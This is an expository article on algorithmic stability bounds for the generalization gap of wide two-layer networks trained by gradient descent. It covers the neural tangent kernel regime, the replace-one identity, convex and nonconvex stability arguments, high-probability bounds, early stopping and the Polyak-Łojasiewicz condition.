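# Stability bounds on the generalization gap of wide neural networks trained by gradient descent

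## What are the generalization gap, algorithmic stability and the neural tangent kernel regime?

The generalization gap is the difference between a trained model's average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. Algorithmic stability means that replacing any one training example and retraining produces nearly the same model. Stability limits the generalization gap because a model that depends little on each training example cannot fit those examples much better than it fits new data. For neural networks, this argument works best in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, a network has so many neurons that gradient descent, the standard training method, barely changes any one of them, and the network behaves almost like a linear model.

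### Losses, gap and excess risk

A training sample S consists of n examples zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), which come independently from one unknown distribution. Each input x is a vector with d coordinates and norm at most R. The label y is a number in regression and either +1 or −1 in binary classification. Write w for the network's weights, f(w, x) for its output and ℓ(w; z) for its loss on one example. Two averages of that loss matter:

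- training loss: L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; zᵢ)
- population loss: L(w) = E ℓ(w; z), the expected loss on a fresh example

If training ends with weights w_T, the generalization gap is L(w_T) − L_S(w_T). Most stability bounds apply to its expected value over the random draw of S, so the gap for a particular sample can exceed the bound. The excess risk is L(w_T) − min L(w), the trained network's population loss minus the smallest population loss that any weights could reach.

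A small gap alone does not mean good performance. Suppose a classification task has equally many labels of each sign and uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f)). A network that outputs 0 for every input has loss log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every example, seen or unseen, so its gap is zero, but it does no better than random guessing. A second network with training loss 0.02 and population loss 0.15 has a larger gap, 0.13, but is far more useful. If the best available weights reach a population loss of 0.10, the excess risks of the two networks are 0.593 and 0.05.

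Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, split the expected excess risk into three parts. The first is the expected generalization gap. The second is the optimization error, which compares the trained network's training loss with that of a reference network that has low population loss and lies close to the starting weights. The third is the approximation error, which measures how far the reference network falls short of the best one. Stability controls only the gap, so a useful theorem needs a separate argument that gradient descent reduces the training loss.

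### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

Each neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ, and the activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output weights aⱼ/√m, with aⱼ = ±1, stay fixed; training changes only the hidden weights, md numbers in all. Starting from weights w₀, usually random, gradient descent repeats the update

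w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L_S(w_t)

for T steps. Here η is the step size, and the product ηT is the training time. Every step uses all n examples, whereas stochastic gradient descent picks one at random.

Lei and colleagues use the squared loss, ½(f(w, x) − y)², as do Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023) use the logistic loss in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, as do Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024) in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*.

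These networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than training examples. For example, Taheri and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights on 12,000 images. Such networks can often fit even random labels, so we can infer little about the gap from a low training loss alone.

A function is Lipschitz with constant B if its output never changes by more than B times the change in its input. It is smooth with constant ρ if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant ρ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure curvature. A twice-differentiable function is convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any point, which means it never curves downward. Both losses are convex in the output f, but the training loss is not convex in the weights w because f is nonlinear in w.

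For the activation, B₁ bounds the first derivative and B₂ the second. B₁ is therefore its Lipschitz constant.

| Activation | B₁ | B₂ | Bounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | about 0.77 | yes |
| softplus, log(1 + eᵘ) | 1 | 1/4 | no |
| ReLU, max(u, 0) | 1 | none (the slope jumps at 0) | no |

All the stability analyses just named need a finite B₂, which rules out ReLU, one of the most common activations. Richards and Kuzborskij, and Lei and colleagues, also require the activation's output to be bounded, which allows tanh but excludes softplus. Taheri and Thrampoulidis drop the boundedness requirement and so admit softplus.

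The original papers differ in notation. L stands for the population loss in Lei and colleagues, for the bound B₂ in Taheri and Thrampoulidis, and for the number of hidden layers in Taheri and colleagues.

### Stability

Averaging is a simple example of a stable procedure. If n numbers lie between −1 and 1, replacing one of them with another number in that range moves their mean by at most 2/n, which is 0.002 when n is 1,000.

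Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with its i-th example replaced by a fresh one, and let w_T⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weights that gradient descent reaches on S⁽ⁱ⁾ from the same initialization. The two training losses differ in one term out of n, so each step adds a difference of order η/n between the two sets of weights. Later steps can shrink, preserve or amplify these differences, and it is hard to determine which they do.

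Uniform stability is the largest change in loss, over all datasets and test points, when one training example is replaced. On-average model stability, which Lei and colleagues use, is the expected squared distance between w_T and w_T⁽ⁱ⁾, averaged over i. It is less strict because it can stay small despite a few influential examples or an unusual dataset. An exact identity relates the effect of replacing one example to the expected generalization gap.

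Stability has the same blind spot as the gap. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the zero-output network is perfectly stable.

### The linearized network and its kernel

Close to the starting weights, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

f_lin(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩

This linearization is linear in w but not in x, because the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) depends on x through the activation. It amounts to a linear model whose input features are the network's own initial gradients. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of those features at two inputs, and for the two-layer network it comes out as

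K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w₀, x), ∇f(w₀, x′)⟩ = ⟨x, x′⟩ · (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(⟨w₀ⱼ, x⟩) σ′(⟨w₀ⱼ, x′⟩)

The sum over neurons is an average, so with random initial weights it converges to a fixed value as m grows. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel for networks of any depth and proved that, in the limit of infinite width, it is deterministic at initialization and stays constant during training. In the paper's simulations, the kernel of a network with 500 neurons per layer grew visibly over 200 steps, while at 10,000 neurons per layer it hardly changed.

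Evaluating the kernel at all pairs of training inputs gives an n × n matrix, also written K. (Richards and Kuzborskij divide it by n.) Under the squared loss this matrix governs training completely in the linearized model. If r_t is the vector of errors f_lin(w_t, xᵢ) − yᵢ, one gradient step gives

r_{t+1} = (I − (η/n) K) r_t

With a small enough step size η, gradient descent multiplies the component of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/n at every step. The error therefore shrinks faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, and doesn't shrink at all along those with eigenvalue zero.

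That difference in speed is one reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues of K/n for 512 handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. After a training time of 1,000, the first part of the error has practically vanished, while 34% of the second and 46% of the third remain. The slow directions are typically the noisier ones, so stopping early leaves much of the noise unlearned. Longer training lowers the training loss but gives individual examples more time to affect the weights. In regression with noisy labels, Richards and Kuzborskij let the number of steps grow more slowly than n. They proved that the population loss then approaches the noise level, the lowest value possible, provided that the network is wide enough and some choice of weights attains that value.

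For classification a different property of the gradient features takes over. The data have NTK margin γ > 0 if some unit vector v satisfies

yᵢ ⟨∇f(w₀, xᵢ), v⟩ ≥ γ for every i

In other words, a linear classifier on the initial gradients classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ. The gradient's norm is at most B₁R, so γ is too. The margin determines how far the weights must move. Moving a distance s along v raises every product yᵢ·f_lin by at least sγ. If the initial outputs are at most C in size, moving a distance of (C + log(1/ε))/γ brings the linearized model's logistic loss below ε. For γ = 0.1, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that distance is about 56. Taheri and Thrampoulidis showed that the real network reaches this loss within a distance of (2C + log(1/ε))/γ, about 66 here, if it is wide enough. The extra C accounts for the network's curvature. Margins can be small;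 for a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem in d dimensions, they proved a margin of order 1/d.

### Why the weights hardly move

The factor 1/√m in front of the sum makes this possible. Suppose that every weight vector moves a distance c/√m. Each neuron's contribution to the output changes by at most B₁Rc/m. Gradient descent moves the weight vectors in directions that reinforce one another, so the m changes can add up to B₁Rc, whatever the width. The total distance ‖w − w₀‖ is c, and the linearization error is at most ½B₂R²c²/√m, which vanishes as the network widens.

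With m = 10,000, d = 100, all constants equal to 1 and standard Gaussian initial weights, each weight vector starts with a length of about 10 and moves by 0.01. The output can still change by 1, and its linear approximation is off by at most 0.005.

Proofs and measurements are consistent with this picture. For wide two-layer ReLU networks trained under the squared loss on a fixed set of examples, the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) bounds each neuron's movement throughout training by a quantity of order 1/√m. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and its linearization produced nearly identical outputs throughout training on 256 examples. Taheri and colleagues trained deeper networks on images and found that the total distance from initialization stayed roughly constant or fell as they increased the width.

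*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this behavior lazy training and attributes it to scale more than to width. Almost any smooth model will train like its linearization if its output is multiplied by a large constant and its initial output is kept near zero. But if the factor in front of the sum is 1/m, each neuron has to move a distance that does not shrink with m before the output changes noticeably. The network then stays nonlinear at any width, and its neurons can learn new features.

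The same authors doubted that laziness explains the success of practical networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a wide ResNet-type network reached 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% in the lazy regime. Part of that drop comes from poor optimization, since the lazy network fitted only 55.0% of its training images. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on a constructed classification task, a network with a penalty on large weights can learn from order d examples, while a predictor built on the fixed kernel needs order d². In the survey *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) accepts that lazy-regime theorems may explain why wide networks converge but doubts that they account for feature learning.

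### Bounds "without the neural tangent kernel"

The title of Richards and Kuzborskij's paper ends with "without the Neural Tangent Kernel", and Taheri and Thrampoulidis describe their results as free of NTK-type analysis. Both descriptions are accurate about the method, because the proofs follow the real network's path and bound its curvature along the way instead of replacing the network with a kernel machine. Richards and Kuzborskij's bound depends on the shortest distance from w₀ to weights that fit the data. The solution of the kernel problem is only one candidate for such weights, so their bound recovers an earlier kernel-based bound and may improve on it.

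Their width conditions nevertheless keep the weights close to their initial values. Richards and Kuzborskij require m to be at least of order (ηT)⁵, and standard arguments show that ‖w_t − w₀‖² is at most of order ηT. Substituting these bounds into the error formula above gives a linearization error of order m^(−3/10), so the network approaches its linear approximation as it widens. Taheri and Thrampoulidis require much less width. Their iterates stay within four times the distance from w₀ to a chosen set of well-fitting weights, and the width condition in their gap theorem then caps the linearization error at 1/8. Increasing m alone does not lower this cap, so their result is at the edge of the NTK regime. Taheri and colleagues describe their theorem for noisy data as "almost in the NTK regime".

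## Why does insensitivity to one training example bound the gap?

If the weights w are fixed before the sample is drawn, the training examples are no different from new ones, so L_S(w) equals L(w) on average. Gradient descent uses the sample to choose w_T and lowers the loss on the same examples that L_S averages, so L_S(w_T) tends to be lower than L(w_T). The size of this gap depends on how strongly each example influences the weights, and an exact identity expresses the relation.

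### The replace-one identity

Draw a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, independently of S. As before, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample with its i-th example replaced, here by z′ᵢ, and training on it produces w_T⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(w_T; z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w_T⁽ⁱ⁾; z′ᵢ)]

Both terms on the right are losses at z′ᵢ, but only w_T⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from training on that point. The expected gap is therefore how much, on average, including a point in the training sample lowers the loss at that point. The proof has three steps.

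1. The point z′ᵢ plays no part in computing w_T, so it serves as a fresh test point: E L(w_T) = E ℓ(w_T; z′ᵢ) for every i.
2. The points zᵢ and z′ᵢ come independently from one distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾, w_T into w_T⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′ᵢ. Hence E ℓ(w_T; zᵢ) = E ℓ(w_T⁽ⁱ⁾; z′ᵢ), and the average of the left side over i is E L_S(w_T).
3. Subtracting the result of step 2 from that of step 1 and averaging over i gives the identity.

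Estimating a mean illustrates the identity. Suppose the model is a single number w, the loss is ½(w − z)², and training returns the mean of n numbers with variance 1. The expected loss is ½(1 + 1/n) at a new point and ½(1 − 1/n) at a point in the sample, because including a point moves the mean slightly towards it. The expected gap is the difference, 1/n. A lookup table that stores every training label and answers wrongly everywhere else is the opposite extreme. Adding a point to its sample lowers the loss at that point from 1 to 0, so the gap is 1 however large n is.

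As Zhao points out, the argument uses only the exchange of names, with no concentration inequality, and it holds for any algorithm at any width. Because the expectation of each loss is taken separately, a proof can start both training runs from the same random weights, which makes them easier to compare. The remaining step is to bound the right-hand side.

### Two definitions of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

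|ℓ(w_T; z) − ℓ(w_T⁽ⁱ⁾; z)| ≤ ε

for every sample, every replacement and every test point z. Each difference in the identity is then at most ε in size, and so is the expected gap. For algorithms that make random choices, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, average the difference over those choices before taking the worst case over data.

The worst case can be infinite. With the squared loss, even a linear model has the gradient (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, which grows without limit as w does. This problem led Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, to define on-average model stability. In its squared form, the definition bounds

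Δ² = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖w_T − w_T⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

There is also a version with the plain distance, whose value never exceeds Δ.

Averaging weakens this condition, but the condition can still be stricter than uniform stability in one respect, because it compares weights rather than losses. If two hidden neurons have the same output weight, swapping their weight vectors changes w, possibly by a lot, without changing the network's function.

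### From weight distance to gap

Suppose first that the loss on every example is Lipschitz in the weights with constant G. Each difference in the identity is then at most G‖w_T − w_T⁽ⁱ⁾‖, so

|E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)]| ≤ G · (1/n) Σᵢ E‖w_T − w_T⁽ⁱ⁾‖ ≤ GΔ

For the two-layer network with the logistic loss, we can take G = B₁R, because the loss changes no faster than the output and the output's gradient has norm at most B₁R. For the squared loss, the smallest G that holds for all weights grows in proportion to √m, even with the bounded activation tanh, because the output can be as large as √m. The Lipschitz conversion therefore becomes worse as the network widens.

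Lei and Ying's other conversion avoids G. It assumes that the loss on each example is nonnegative and smooth with constant ρ. Exchanging names once more turns the identity into

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(w_T⁽ⁱ⁾; zᵢ) − ℓ(w_T; zᵢ)]

Smoothness means that the loss never rises above its tangent by more than a quadratic term:

ℓ(w_T⁽ⁱ⁾; zᵢ) − ℓ(w_T; zᵢ) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(w_T; zᵢ), w_T⁽ⁱ⁾ − w_T⟩ + (ρ/2)‖w_T⁽ⁱ⁾ − w_T‖²

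The gradient here belongs to an example on which the network has trained, and it has to be small if the loss there is small. To see why, take one gradient step of size 1/ρ on that example alone. Smoothness guarantees that the step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2ρ). The loss cannot fall below zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2ρℓ. This is the self-bounding property of smooth nonnegative functions. Inserting it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the examples gives

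E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ Δ √(2ρ E L_S(w_T)) + (ρ/2)Δ²

This bound is Lei and Ying's theorem with its free parameter set to the best value. Lei and colleagues use this form for shallow networks. Unlike the Lipschitz conversion, it bounds the gap only from above, but an upper bound is all that is needed.

The training loss now appears in the bound. Let ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1. With a training loss of 0.5, the bound is 0.105, about the same as the 0.1 that the Lipschitz conversion gives for G = 1. The bound falls to 0.015 when the training loss is 0.005, and to 0.005 when the fit is perfect. For a network that fits its training data closely, the bound scales with Δ² instead of Δ. If Δ is of order 1/√n, the bound improves from order 1/√n to order 1/n.

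The smoothness constant also behaves better with width than G does. For the squared loss, Lei and colleagues obtain

ρ = R²(B₁² + B₀B₂ + B₂C/√m)

where B₀ bounds the activation's output and C bounds the labels. The output can grow like √m, but the network's second derivative shrinks like 1/√m, and the two factors cancel. With tanh and R = C = 1, ρ is about 1.8 at any large width. The cancellation relies on B₀, which is why these regression results require a bounded activation.

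### Convex losses

Both conversions require a bound on how far apart the two training runs drift. Hardt and colleagues gave the standard argument for stochastic gradient descent. Its central quantity is the expansiveness of a step, the largest factor by which the step can increase the distance between two weight vectors.

For a convex loss that is smooth with constant ρ, a gradient step of size η ≤ 2/ρ has expansiveness at most 1. Let u and v be two weight vectors, g and h the gradients there, and expand the square:

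‖(u − ηg) − (v − ηh)‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨g − h, u − v⟩ + η²‖g − h‖²

Convexity and smoothness imply ⟨g − h, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖g − h‖²/ρ, a property called co-coercivity. The last two terms therefore add up to at most −η(2/ρ − η)‖g − h‖², which is not positive.

Now run the method on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ with the same starting weights and the same random choices. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both samples share, and the distance between the runs does not grow. With probability 1/n it uses the replaced example. Each run then moves by at most ηG, which adds at most 2ηG to the distance. The expected distance thus grows by at most 2ηG/n per step and reaches at most 2GηT/n after T steps. Multiplying by G once more gives

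|E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)]| ≤ 2G²ηT/n

For G = 1, η = 0.5, T = 200 and n = 1,000, the training time ηT is 100 and the bound is 0.2. Doubling the number of steps T doubles the bound, and doubling the sample size n halves it. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, which makes the approach attractive for overparameterized models.

Full-batch gradient descent obeys the same bound. The replaced example contributes to every step with weight 1/n, so the increase per step is always at most 2ηG/n, not just on average. On a convex loss, the optimization error of gradient descent falls like 1/(ηT), while the stability bound rises like ηT/n. The two balance when ηT is of order √n, and both are then of order 1/√n.

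Lei and Ying sharpened this argument with the self-bounding property. In their analysis of stochastic gradient descent, √(2ρL_S(w_t)) replaces G at each step, so an example that the model already fits adds little to the distance between the two runs. If ρ = 1 and the training loss stayed near 0.02 in the example above, the bound on the expected distance would drop from 0.2 to 0.04. If some weights have zero population loss, they prove an excess risk bound of order 1/n for the averaged weights after about n steps. The version with G gives 1/√n at best.

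### Nonconvex losses and shrinking steps

A network's loss is not convex in its weights, and smoothness alone guarantees only that a gradient step multiplies the distance between two weight vectors by at most 1 + ηρ, where η is the step size and ρ is the smoothness constant. Over 200 steps with η = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a small initial difference could grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵.

Hardt and colleagues keep this growth in check by letting the step size shrink at least as fast as c/t at step t. The product of the factors 1 + ρc/t up to step T is then of order T^(ρc), so exponential growth becomes polynomial. They also exploit the randomness of the method. Until the method first draws the replaced example, the two runs are identical, and the chance that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. By the time the runs separate, the steps have usually become small. For losses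 between 0 and 1 this gives, up to a factor that hardly differs from 1,

|E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)]| ≤ t₀/n + (2G²/(ρn)) (T/t₀)^(ρc)

The t₀ that minimizes the right side gives a bound of order T^(ρc/(ρc+1))/n. (The paper writes β for ρ.) With G = ρ = c = 1, T = 200 and n = 1,000, the best t₀ is 20 and the bound is 0.04.

This bound is smaller than the convex bound of 0.2, but it applies after very little training. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to a training time of only 5.9 after 200 steps, compared with 100 before. A million steps raise the total to 14.4. In the linearized model with the handwritten-digit kernel described earlier, a training time of 14.4 leaves about 52% of the error along the first eigenvector and 98% along the second. Reaching a training time of 1,000 would take about 10⁴³⁴ steps.

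Raising c lengthens the training time but weakens the bound. As ρc grows, the exponent ρc/(ρc + 1) approaches 1 and the bound approaches T/n, which only bounds the chance that the method has drawn the replaced example at all. T/n exceeds 1 once training goes past one pass over the data.

Richards and Kuzborskij identified an obstacle for neural networks, which is that with steps of 1/t, the known convergence results guarantee only that the training loss stays of order 1, so a small gap does not imply a small population loss. They also considered an assumption from earlier work that the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the distance of the training loss from its minimum. Under that assumption, the gap is of order ρ/(μn) without shrinking steps. For wide networks, however, ρ/μ can be as large as the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of K/n. On typical random inputs that inverse is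 of order n/d, which cancels the n in the denominator.

For full-batch gradient descent on nonconvex losses, Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability. Every step uses every example, so the two runs differ from the first step. If they start near a ridge between two valleys of the training loss, a tiny difference can send them into different valleys.

Their experiments suggest that real networks are much more stable than this worst case. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, using three image collections and a text corpus. The distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and halving the step size typically about halved the gap. The bound therefore seems to be loose because of the factor 1 + ηρ, which depends on the loss only through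 its smoothness. Later proofs replace it with a factor that approaches 1 as the network widens, which permits constant step sizes.

### One sample instead of the average

All these bounds concern the expected gap, but anyone who trains a network has only one sample. The gap can be positive on some samples and negative on others, so it can average near zero even when it is large on individual samples. The excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it, but the resulting bound is weak. If the expected excess risk is 0.01, the inequality guarantees with 99% confidence only that the actual excess risk is at most 1.

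When the loss lies between 0 and some M, uniform stability also gives a much stronger result, a bound on the gap that holds with high probability. Replacing one example changes the trained model's population loss by at most ε and its training loss by at most ε + M/n. A quantity that depends on n independent examples, and changes by at most a when one of them changes, typically fluctuates by no more than about a√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff used this fact to bound the gap, with probability 1 − δ, by the sum of two terms. The sampling term, M√(log(1/δ)/n), is present even for weights fixed in advance. The stability term scales as ε√n for fixed δ, so it does not shrink as n grows when ε is 1/√n, the level that gradient descent reaches on convex losses at ηT = √n.

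Four later papers reduced the stability term. The first was *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018). *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made the term proportional to ε up to logarithmic factors, which gave nearly optimal bounds for stochastic gradient descent with several passes over the data. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and weakened the dependence on δ. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026) removed the remaining factor of log n. The table omits constant factors, and its last column uses n = 10,000, ε = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.01.

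| Year | Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | ε √(n log(1/δ)) | 2.15 |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrák | √(Mε log(1/δ)) | 0.21 |
| 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | ε log n · log(n/δ) | 1.27 |
| 2019 | Bousquet and colleagues | ε log n · log(1/δ) | 0.42 |
| 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε log(1/δ) | 0.05 |

With the explicit constants from Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's theorem, the 0.05 in the last row becomes about 4.1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require ε ≈ 0.00024. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, proved that no argument from uniform stability and bounded loss alone can remove the factor log(1/δ).

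Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that high-probability bounds on the gap stop improving once ε is below M/√n, because the sampling term then dominates. The smooth conversion can give an expected gap of order 1/n for well-fitted data, but there is thus no high-probability counterpart of that order for a single training sample. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy did obtain a rate of order log n/n for the excess risk, but under extra conditions such as strong convexity.

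The results for wide networks mostly use on-average model stability, which these theorems do not cover. Suppose an algorithm memorizes its data on 1% of samples, with a gap of 1, and has no gap on the rest. Its expected gap is only 0.01, yet no bound below 1 can hold with 99.9% confidence. On-average stability allows such an algorithm because it averages over samples, but uniform stability with a small ε rules it out. The theorems also require a bounded loss, which network analyses often lack because the logistic loss has no upper limit when the weights can grow freely.

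Some recent work relaxes these requirements. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) requires the stability condition to hold only on average over an algorithm's random choices, such as its initial weights, but still for every pair of neighboring datasets. *Stability Beyond Bounded Differences* (Qianqian Lei, Bonnerjee, Han and Wu, 2026) allows unbounded losses if the effect of replacing one example has finite moments. The failure probability then falls partly as a power of the gap's size instead of exponentially, and the power depends on how many moments are finite. On-average model stability controls only the second moment of the weight distance.

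## How stable is gradient descent when the network is exactly linear in its weights?

In the infinite-width limit, the tangent features φⱼ = ∇f(w₀, xⱼ) stay fixed during training, and the network trains exactly like its linearization. Any loss that is convex in the output is then also convex in the weights, so the bound 2G²ηT/n for convex losses applies. For the squared loss, we can also solve for the difference between the two training runs and see how much each direction in weight space contributes to that difference.

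### The difference between two runs

Let δ_t = w_t⁽ⁱ⁾ − w_t. The two training losses share n − 1 examples, and subtracting one gradient step from the other gives

δ_{t+1} = (I − ηH) δ_t + (η/n) g_t, where H = (1/n) Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ

The matrix H is the Hessian of L_S and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K/n. The vector g_t is the loss gradient on the old example zᵢ minus the loss gradient on the new example z′ᵢ, both at the weights w_t⁽ⁱ⁾. Each step multiplies the perturbation accumulated so far by I − ηH and adds a new perturbation of order η/n.

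Along each eigenvector of H the recursion involves only one number. Let λ be the eigenvalue, with ηλ ≤ 1, and suppose that the component of g_t in this direction has constant size c. The two runs start together, so after T steps their distance in this direction is a geometric sum:

(c/n) · η[1 + (1 − ηλ) + … + (1 − ηλ)^(T−1)] = (c/n) · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ

If the component varies but never exceeds c in size, the right side is an upper bound. The factor multiplying c/n is at most ηT, because each of the T terms is at most η. It is also at most 1/λ, because the numerator is at most 1.

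With η = 0.5 and T = 200, the training time ηT is 100. For λ = 0.01 the factor is about 63. For λ = 0.1 it is about 10, because a perturbation in this direction shrinks to 0.6% of its size within 100 steps. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, the runs end up at most 0.13 apart in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. The general convex argument, with G = 1, gives a bound of 0.2 regardless of curvature.

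### Directions that the features do not span

The matrix I − ηH shrinks distances only in directions that the training features span. A network with 10,000 neurons and 100 input coordinates has a million trainable weights, but 1,000 examples span at most 1,000 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 999,000, H has eigenvalue zero and the factor is the full ηT.

Gradient descent moves the weights only along the features of its training examples, so neither run moves along most of these directions. Only the run on S⁽ⁱ⁾ moves along the part of the new feature φ′ᵢ that is perpendicular to every feature of S, and no contraction brings the two runs back together in that direction. They stop separating there only when the run on S⁽ⁱ⁾ has fitted z′ᵢ, because the perturbation is proportional to the remaining error on that example. The two runs therefore generally end at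 different weights, however long training lasts.

### Early stopping

Using the ceiling ηT in every direction recovers the convex bound, which needs no assumption about the eigenvalues. This bound holds for wide networks with millions of flat directions, but it grows with training time, so stopping early keeps it small.

Early stopping has nearly the same effect here as ridge regression, which adds a penalty (κ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the training loss. The penalty raises every eigenvalue by κ, so the factor becomes 1/(λ + κ). With κ = 1/(ηT) = 0.01, the two methods compare as follows.

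| Eigenvalue λ | Factor for gradient descent (η = 0.5, T = 200) | Factor for ridge regression (κ = 0.01) | Ceiling 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 0.001 | 95 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning* that, when gradient descent takes very small steps, stopping it at any given time gives nearly the same test error as regression with a matching penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability bound for regression with penalty κ is of order 1/(κn), which is again ηT/n when κ = 1/(ηT).

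The upper limit on training time is more than an artifact of the proof. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied gradient descent on linear regression with noisy labels and more weights than examples. For the case where the k-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is k^(−α), with α > 1, they proved that the excess risk goes to zero as n grows if the training time increases without limit but more slowly than n. ηT/n also goes to zero in this range, but they tracked the excess risk along the training path instead of using stability.

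The excess risk in this case does not go to zero if training continues until the model fits every training label exactly (interpolates). The number of feature directions strong enough to matter individually grows in proportion to n, and the interpolating model fits label noise in all of them. In a simulation with α = 2, the final error was more than 100 times that of the best early-stopped model. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with 20% label noise. Its test error was 2.88% at the best stopping time and 19.9% at the end of training.

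### Bounds that do not depend on training time

The other ceiling, 1/λ, does not grow with T, so it might give a bound for networks trained to convergence. Most such results assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which is the assumption on gradient norms that Richards and Kuzborskij considered:

‖∇L_S(w)‖² ≥ 2μ (L_S(w) − min L_S) for some μ > 0

In the linear model, let r be the vector of training errors and K the kernel matrix. Then L_S = ‖r‖²/(2n) and ‖∇L_S‖² = rᵀKr/n², so when K is invertible, the PL condition holds with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of K/n. If K is singular, it holds with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue instead. The PL condition allows infinitely many minimizers and even nonconvex losses, but it requires every point where the gradient vanishes to be a global minimum.

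*Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (Charles and Papailiopoulos, 2017) uses the condition to bound the stability of any algorithm that approaches a global minimum. If the loss on each example is Lipschitz with constant G, removing an example changes the expected loss at that example by at most 2G²/(μ(n − 1)), plus a term that vanishes as the optimization error does. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions* (Lei and Ying, 2021) gives a short argument for the case where an example is replaced instead of removed. Suppose training on S reaches an exact minimizer w of L_S, and training on S⁽ⁱ⁾ reaches an exact minimizer w⁽ⁱ⁾ of the training loss on S⁽ⁱ⁾.

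1. The gradient of the training loss on S⁽ⁱ⁾ vanishes at w⁽ⁱ⁾. The gradient of L_S at the same point comes only from the exchanged example, so its norm is at most 2G/n.
2. By the PL condition, L_S(w⁽ⁱ⁾) exceeds the minimum of L_S by at most (2G/n)²/(2μ) = 2G²/(μn²).
3. Exchanging the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ shows that the expected value of ℓ(w⁽ⁱ⁾; zᵢ) − ℓ(w; zᵢ) is n times the expected excess in step 2. The expected gap is therefore at most 2G²/(μn).

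Neither the step size nor the number of steps appears in this bound. Lei and Ying also replaced G with the smoothness constant ρ of the loss on each example. If ρ ≤ μn/4, their theorem bounds the expected amount by which the population loss exceeds the minimum training loss:

E[L(w_T) − min L_S] ≤ (16ρ/(μn)) E[min L_S] + (ρ/(2μ)) E[L_S(w_T) − min L_S]
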